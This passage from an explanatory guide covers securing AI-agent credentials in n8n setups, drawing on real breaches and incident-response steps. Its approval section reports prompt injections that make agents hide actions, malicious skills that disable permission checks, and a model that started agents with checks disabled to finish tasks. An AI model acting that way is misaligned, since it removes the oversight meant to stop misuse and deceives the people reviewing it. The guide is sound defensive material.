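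The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) explains that Console could enforce a budget only on requests that passed through it, so someone with a copied key could bypass the budget by contacting the provider directly. Deleting the key from Console didn't prevent this, because the provider would keep accepting the key until its owner revoked it with the provider. A spending limit set with the provider would still have applied to requests made with a copied key.

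Several users reported charges they had not made, including one with $449 across two providers and another with $1,700. OpenCode has not confirmed that anyone copied or used a key. It said the breach was related to a large-scale distillation attack but did not explain the connection. It also hasn't said how the intruder got in or how many keys the old system held. The 1.4% is hard to interpret without the total number of Console users, because the 13 million monthly users that OpenCode's chief executive claimed in July were for OpenCode as a whole.

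People who entered their keys only in OpenCode's desktop or command-line app were not affected, because those apps store keys on the user's own computer. Local storage isn't always safer, though, because a malicious skill on the same computer could read a key that Console would have kept out of its reach. The choice depends on whether the company is more worried about its own machines or about the broker's operator. Either way, each tool should have its own key, so that a stolen key does less damage and the owner can tell which tool it came from.

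When a company that runs its own broker moves its keys to a new server, the copies on the old system keep working. The company should delete them promptly, along with any backups it no longer needs, and replace the keys once the move is complete.

Hardware could make keys harder to steal. *Agent Authenticator* (November 2026) describes a design that keeps an agent's keys in hardware that does not export them. An intruder might still use a key while inside the system, but could not copy it. This works only if the service accepts logins with such keys. If it accepts only an ordinary API key, the broker still has to store a secret that a thief can copy.

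### Asking a person before risky actions

Human approval can stop misuse that the broker's rules allow. The agent prepares an action, such as a refund, and the workflow waits until an employee approves it. *Agent Authenticator* would tie each approval to a specific action and record who gave it, so a general permission to "handle refunds" would not be enough.

Approval takes time, and people get careless when they have to give it too often. Suppose the support agent answers 150 emails a day. If an employee spends 20 seconds checking each reply, that takes 50 minutes, which may be most of the time the agent was supposed to save. If only refunds and emails to new addresses need approval, there might be 6 requests a day, which would take two minutes. The employee is also more likely to read 6 requests properly than 150. Liu, Wang and colleagues point to consent fatigue, where people faced with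 many prompts start accepting them without thinking.

Some products ask for approval only once, when the user installs a skill. In a December 2025 demonstration, researchers built a skill that was supposed to make animated images but could also download and run ransomware. The user's approval of the image tool covered everything else it did.

The employee should see the actual recipient, the amount and the full text, taken from the request itself. The agent's own summary is a poor basis for a decision, because a successful injection can make the agent hide what it is doing or invent a harmless explanation. The full log of its actions is more reliable but often too long to check.

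The approval step must also be outside the agent's control. Besides the Slack skill that banned questions to the user, Liu, Chen and colleagues found three skills that switched off a coding agent's permission checks. An agent may get around such checks even without an attacker. While monitoring its internal use of a new model, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model started other agents with permission checks disabled, to finish a user's task. These and similar workarounds occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. If n8n or the broker enforces the approval, the agent can't skip it by changing its own settings.

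Automatic checks can handle some of the actions that are too frequent for a person to review. Anthropic's strongest safeguards scan what the agent reads for injected instructions, then use a second model to block dangerous actions. They stopped every attack in the test with web pages. In the harder programming test, which did not include the check on actions, scanning what the agent read let 12.80% of attempts through. For the support agent, automatic checks are reasonable for routine replies, where a mistake requires only an apology. An employee should still approve refunds above a small amount, deletions and any email to a new address, even if a customer who writes at night has to wait until morning.

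## Limiting the damage and replacing credentials after a compromise

Vetting, isolation and human approval make credential theft less likely, but any of them can fail. The example company's losses then depend on what the stolen credentials permit and how soon somebody revokes them. Much of the work that limits those losses has to happen before the theft.

### One narrow credential per workflow

Five of the company's workflows share an AI key, six share a chat key and four share the password to the sales database. Giving each workflow its own credentials would replace those 3 with 15 and raise the total from 24 to 36. The company would have more credentials to track, but each would permit less, and the owner could revoke one without stopping other workflows. The services' usage records would also show which workflow's key a thief was using.

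The owner has to narrow the permissions at the service that issues the credential, and the right setting can be hard to find. Google Ads, for example, has a single OAuth permission for both reading figures and editing campaigns. To get a read-only token for the Monday workflow, the company can create a Google Ads user with read-only access and approve the connection as that user. The nightly backup workflow has an administrator key to the cloud account but only needs to add files to one storage area.

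Excessive permissions caused much of the damage at Zeabur, which hosts applications for developers. Lin (2026) reports in *Zeabur August 2026 security incident* that on August 27 the attacker exploited a flaw in a chat application that a customer ran on Zeabur's shared servers. From there the attacker reached a cache of routing information, where Zeabur had also stored some of its older API keys. These keys had no expiry date or permission limits, and one belonged to an administrator.

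The attacker used that key to read the settings of an internal service, found another key with full control of Zeabur's AWS account, and logged in with it about three minutes later. The attacker got the last credential, a database password, from a clean-up job on the shared servers. The password gave access to far more data than the job needed, and the attacker used it to read customers' environment variables. If Zeabur had limited the password to the data the job needed, the attacker probably couldn't have reached customers' secrets this way.

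### One instance with 24 credentials, or four with six

Suppose the company gives its marketing, support, sales and operations teams an n8n instance each, with six credentials per instance and none in common. The cloud key belongs to operations. The table shows what one malicious community node obtains:

| Where the malicious node runs | With broad permissions | With narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
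| The single instance with 24 credentials | All 24, including full control of the cloud account | All 24, each good for one job |
| The marketing instance | 6, including the power to spend the advertising budget | 6, including a token that only reads advertising figures |
| The operations instance | 6 at first, then the other 18 from the backups | 6, because the backup key can't read the backups |

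The company needs both separate instances and narrow permissions. The operations instance holds a cloud key that can download the backups of all four instances, and each backup includes that instance's database and master key. With permissions that broad, separating the instances delays a thief by only a few minutes. Narrow permissions alone are not enough either, because a thief with 24 limited credentials can still do a different kind of harm with each.

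The numbers apply if each instance has its own master key, its own database and at least its own container and volume, and if only one instance runs the node. If all four teams install the node, the thief gets everything again. If the company copies one AI key to all four instances, a theft from any of them exposes the key that every team uses.

Running four instances also means updating four servers or containers each time n8n fixes a flaw. A company this small might do better with two instances, keeping the community nodes and the AI agent on one and the cloud key and sales database password on the other.

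### Short-lived tokens

If n8n runs on a cloud machine, the backup workflow can use the machine's temporary credentials instead of a permanent cloud key. A malicious node could still request those credentials while it runs, but an old backup would contain no usable cloud key.

If a service offers only long-lived keys, the owner can set an expiry date where the service allows one. A forgotten key will then eventually stop working, but any workflow that uses the key will also stop on that date unless somebody replaces it before then.

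### Spending caps

A spending cap limits the loss even when nobody notices the theft. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which had no way at the time to cap spending on the key. ITPro reports that the attackers used $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR wasn't billed because a model developer had given it the credits for free. The extra traffic didn't stand out because METR's staff were used to running large experiments and seeing odd errors.

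Companies with irregular, heavy AI use should therefore rely less on alerts. Alerts can also miss the early stage of a theft. Help Net Security describes a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victim's alerts.

A thief who uses up a spending cap also stops the company's own workflows. Suppose the five AI workflows share a cap of $200 a month. A thief with one stolen key can spend all of it and stop all five. If each workflow has its own key with a cap of $40, the same theft costs $40 and stops one workflow, although a thief who takes all five keys can still spend $200. A daily limit is better where the provider offers one. At $10 a day, a theft that goes unnoticed for three days costs $30.

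Spending on cloud accounts is harder to cap, because a cloud provider's budget feature often only sends a warning. The company has to rely instead on permissions and on quotas, which limit how much of a service an account can use.

### What an external secrets manager adds

An external secrets manager, such as HashiCorp Vault or AWS Secrets Manager, is a separate service that stores secrets and gives them to programs that log in. n8n can connect to both, but has reserved this feature for its Enterprise plan. With a secrets manager connected, the credential form in n8n contains a reference to the secret instead of the secret itself.

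The main benefit of a secrets manager is central rotation. If several instances use the same database password, the administrator changes it once in the manager, and every instance picks up the new value. The manager also logs each time a program reads a secret. The log can show a login from an unfamiliar address, but because n8n fetches its secrets at regular intervals and keeps them in memory, it usually doesn't show which workflow used a secret.

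While a workflow runs, n8n receives the real secret from the secrets manager because the node needs it. Malicious code inside n8n can steal the secret at that point, or use n8n's login to the manager to request every secret that login can read. Each n8n instance should therefore have its own login, with access only to that instance's secrets.

Refresh tokens usually stay in n8n as well. n8n receives them when a user approves a connection and saves them in its own database. For the Google Ads credential, the manager could hold the developer token and the client secret, but the refresh token would remain in n8n's database.

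A stolen copy of the `n8n-data` volume would no longer contain the secrets that the company had moved to the secrets manager, but it would still contain n8n's login to the manager and the master key that decrypts that login. The company can make the login useless to most thieves by having the manager accept it only from the n8n server's address. A secrets manager is probably more work than it saves for one small instance, but it becomes worthwhile when several instances or other programs need the same secrets.

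### The order of response

Suppose an employee notices that one of the example company's community nodes has contacted an unknown address. The company should take these steps:

1. Isolate the instance by cutting its network connections, without deleting anything.
2. Copy the logs to a place that the instance can't reach.
3. List every credential that the instance could read.
4. Create replacements on a clean computer and keep them out of the old instance.
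5. Revoke the old credentials at the services that issued them.
6. Test that the old credentials fail.
7. Look for accounts, keys and workflows that the intruder left behind.
8. Rebuild n8n with a new master key, then enter the replacements.

Creating replacements before revoking the old credentials avoids an outage in other programs that use them. But isolating n8n has already stopped its workflows, so the company should immediately revoke any credential that only n8n uses and create the replacement afterward. The thieves that Read and McCarthy tracked tested stolen AI keys within 30 minutes, so the company should revoke AI keys without waiting for replacements.

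Keys administrators use to log in to servers are the main exception, because revoking one too early can lock the company out. ITLDC's *VDS Management Platform Security Incident Notice* (2026), written for customers of a hosting company, recommends creating a new SSH key pair on a trusted machine, installing the new public key everywhere needed, checking that it works, and only then removing the old one.

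Heaton recommends that the company practise before a compromise by timing the replacement of its most important credential, and that it fix the process if this takes more than an hour or breaks something. If each replacement takes 15 minutes, one person needs six hours for 24 credentials and an hour and a half for six. Dividing credentials among separate instances therefore shortens the response and reduces the number stolen when one instance is compromised.

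### Isolating the instance and saving the evidence

The administrator can cut the connections with a firewall rule outside the container, leaving only a route for investigators. Deleting the container would destroy evidence that exists only inside it, and restarting it would clear its memory and could run the malicious node again. Isolation stops the node from sending out more data, but it doesn't stop a thief from using copied credentials on another computer.

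The company should save n8n's logs, a copy of the `n8n-data` volume and the firewall's traffic records. It must move the logs off the server because an intruder may have altered them and because n8n automatically deletes old execution records. The copy of the volume contains every credential and the master key, so it needs strict protection until the company has revoked them all.

Usage and billing records from the AI and cloud providers belong in the same collection, because they show when the misuse began and the company may need them for a refund. iTnews reports that after the Railway break-in, OpenAI reviewed refund claims case by case. Lin asks Zeabur's customers not to put complete, working keys into support tickets, which is good advice for any claim.

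### Northflank: rotating before the cause is known

Customers of a hosted platform can't isolate the server themselves, so they depend on how fast the vendor warns them. Northflank, which hosts applications and databases, learned of an attack on October 30, 2026 from the security company Wiz. The times below, in UTC, come from Northflank (2026) and, for the last two rows, from TrustList's *Northflank tells every customer to rotate secrets after a breach*:

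| Time | After the alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11:43 | 0 min | Wiz sends a threat alert, which engineers review a minute later |
| 12:02 | 19 min | Northflank applies a first network patch |
| 12:50 | 1 h 7 min | It applies another patch |
| 13:00 | 1 h 17 min | It asks Wiz's incident-response team for help |
| 13:05 | 1 h 22 min | It applies further patches |
| 13:40 | 1 h 57 min | It tells customers to replace their environment variables immediately |
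| 13:58 | 2 h 15 min | It tells them to assume that all environment variables have been decrypted |
| 15:12 | 3 h 29 min | Several customers confirm that someone has used their AI keys |
| 23:38 | 11 h 55 min | It links the misuse to the wider attacks on AI credentials |
| 01:04 | 13 h 21 min | It turns on audit logs for all customers, including those on free plans |

Northflank's engineers responded quickly to the alert, but the company posted nothing on its status page for almost two hours. If the thieves worked as fast as those in Wiz's other cases, they had time to test the keys before any customer could revoke one. This is another reason to set spending caps, which limit charges even before anyone raises an alarm.

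The advice to assume the worst was sound. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reports that by November 1 the company had still not disclosed how the attackers got in or how many customers they had reached. Anyone who waited for those answers before replacing their credentials would have left stolen keys working for at least two days.

A narrower warning can miss affected customers, as Zeabur's first notice did. Zeabur sent it at 08:53 on August 28, based on incomplete evidence, and sent a corrected notice eight hours later. Replacing a key that nobody stole wastes perhaps 15 minutes, but a thief with an AI key that has no spending cap can run up charges worth far more than that in the same time.

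Northflank also made its own tools for replacing database passwords available to everyone, starting with PostgreSQL and MongoDB. A platform that already offers such tools to all its customers saves them time after a break-in. Audit logs also help more if they are already on, because logs that a platform turns on after a break-in may contain nothing about it.

### Zeabur: the tokens that a rotation missed

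On September 4, after the August break-in, Zeabur (2026) announced on its status page that it had completed "a comprehensive rotation of relevant internal credentials and passwords". Lin went further, reporting that the company had "disabled or rotated every internal administrative key".

Less than six weeks later, on October 14 and 15, an attacker got in with administrator credentials that Zeabur had stored unencrypted. Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026) reports that some of the administrator tokens had been active since January 2024 and had no expiry date. The rotation had left old administrator credentials working. The attacker read the names and values of more than 3.2 million environment variables from 321,810 accounts. Zeabur says the attacker may have obtained the credentials during the August break-in, but has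 not confirmed this.

Zeabur told its customers to replace all their secrets, including those they had already replaced after August. It then announced that it would shut down by the end of December. Its founder blamed the two break-ins and the complexity of its systems.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, made a similar mistake after a malicious npm package reached its systems in May. It quickly replaced many of the tokens that its automated GitHub tasks used but missed one, which the attackers used to get into the company's code repositories. A later review found that they had compromised a task the company had judged unaffected. The attackers demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay.

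In both cases the list of credentials to replace was incomplete. A company that lists only what it knows the attacker touched will miss whatever the investigation has not yet found. The example company should start from everything the n8n instance could read: all 24 credentials, the environment variables, any keys typed into nodes, the machine's own cloud permissions, and any secrets saved in execution records.

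The company can then check the list against each service's settings page, which usually shows every valid key and its creation date. If a key from before the break-in is still valid after the rotation, the company either missed it or has a good reason to keep it. A token from January 2024 would have stood out in such a list.

The company should begin with the credentials that give access to others. The support mailbox comes first, because the thief could use it to reset passwords and intercept messages about the new keys. The cloud administrator key is next, followed by the AI key and the sales database password. The chat key can wait until last because it can only post in one channel.

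### Why a deleted credential keeps working

Deleting a credential in n8n removes only n8n's copy. The service that issued the key accepts it from anyone until its own record of valid keys changes. menow.fr's *Des clés API d’IA utilisées sans autorisation* makes the same point about Northflank, where replacing the stored value doesn't revoke the old key. A thief can then keep using the old key while the customer's application works normally with the new one.

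After its April break-in, Vercel warned customers that stolen secrets would keep working even if they deleted their projects or accounts, and told them to replace the secrets before deleting anything. The order matters because a project may be the only record of which secrets it used. Customers leaving Zeabur before it shuts down face the same problem.

OAuth credentials need more care because an access token expires by itself, but an attacker can use its refresh token to get new ones for months. RFC 7009, the OAuth standard for revoking tokens, allows a service to revoke an access token and leave the refresh token valid. A service that revokes the refresh token should also revoke the access tokens from the same approval, if it can. The simplest method is usually to remove the application's access on the account's security page.

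Changing a password does not reliably cancel stolen tokens. At Google, a password change cancels refresh tokens that include access to Gmail, but not those for most other services, so the affected company's Google Ads token would still work. The company should also replace its Google Ads developer token and the OAuth application's client secret, which a thief needs to use a copied refresh token.

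Some access tokens outlive the key that produced them. On Google Cloud, a program can use the long-lived key of a service account (an account for software) to obtain access tokens that normally last up to an hour. Deleting the key prevents new tokens, but Google still accepts existing ones until they expire because it does not need the key to check them. If an hour is too long, an administrator can disable the service account, which also stops any legitimate program that uses it. On AWS, temporary credentials can last up to 12 hours if they belong to a role, or up to 36 hours if a user's long-lived key produced them directly. An administrator can block all temporary credentials issued before a chosen time.

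Changing n8n's master key does not protect a database copy that has already been stolen. A thief who also has the old key can decrypt the credentials on any computer, and only revoking them stops them from working. The rebuilt instance still needs a new master key, because a thief who kept the old one could otherwise use it to decrypt the replacement credentials in a later backup.

A few secrets, such as the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, have no issuer who can revoke them. If a wallet's key is stolen, the owner has to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it. Read and McCarthy mention an alleged theft of about $371,000 in cryptocurrency with keys stored on Railway, a claim Infobae describes as unverified.

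### Testing that the old credentials fail

The UK Ministry of Justice's incident log *Multiple secrets leaked to public* (2025) describes how engineers confirmed that a leaked GitHub token no longer worked. After revoking the token, they used it to send GitHub a harmless request, which GitHub rejected with a 401 error and the message "Bad credentials". They then searched the audit log for unexpected uses of the token, since revocation doesn't undo anything a thief did earlier.

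The engineers disabled the token before removing the secrets from the repository's history. The pull request and the commit stayed on GitHub until its support staff deleted them the next day. If the engineers had cleaned up the repository first, the token would have kept working in the meantime.

The example company should run its tests from a clean computer, because the firewall would make every request from the isolated server fail, whether or not the key still worked. An error about missing permissions or too many requests can mean that the service still recognizes the key. The company should wait an hour after deleting the key before treating Google Cloud tokens as invalid.

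### What an intruder leaves behind

An intruder who expects to lose the stolen credentials may create new ones. Help Net Security reports that attackers in Mandiant's cases left extra accounts behind, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. The attacker in METR's incident added an SSH key to the server. In August, Zeabur's attacker used the stolen administrator key to create new access keys for Zeabur's AI service, which the company had to find and revoke separately.

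The company should check n8n, the server and every service whose credential the intruder could have used:

| Place | What to look for |
|---|---|
| n8n | Unknown users, API tokens and MCP keys; workflows with a schedule or public web address; files in `.n8n/custom` |
| The server | SSH keys, scheduled tasks and programs that nobody recognizes |
| Support mailbox | Forwarding rules and newly approved applications |
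| Cloud account | New users, keys and roles; AI services that the company did not turn on |
| AI provider | New keys, new team members and raised spending limits |
| Sales database | New database users and changed permissions |

Creation dates are more useful than names, because an intruder can choose a name that sounds official. The company should ask its staff about every item created since the malicious node arrived, and delete those that nobody can explain. If the intruder controlled the cloud account, the company has to do this check before creating new keys there, because the intruder could use an extra administrator account to read or replace them.

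### Rebuilding the instance

Setting up a new server with a current version of n8n and a new master key is safer than cleaning the old one, because code with n8n's privileges could have changed n8n itself. Restoring the old database would bring back the intruder's users, tokens and workflows, so the company should export its 12 workflows as files and read each one before importing it. Community nodes need the same checks as when they were first installed.

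The company also has to close the route that the intruder used before it enters the replacement credentials, or an intruder can steal those too. Closing the route isn't enough if the old credentials still work. Chatwoot's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the company, which makes customer-support software, fixed a flaw in the software behind its blog but did not replace the keys that the flaw might have exposed. An attacker with one of those keys added spam links to the blog's posts until September, when Chatwoot noticed and revoked the key.

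The old server can stay disconnected until the investigation is over. Before discarding it, the company should erase its disk and any copies of the volume it no longer needs. The credentials on them won't work by then, but the execution records may still contain customers' emails.
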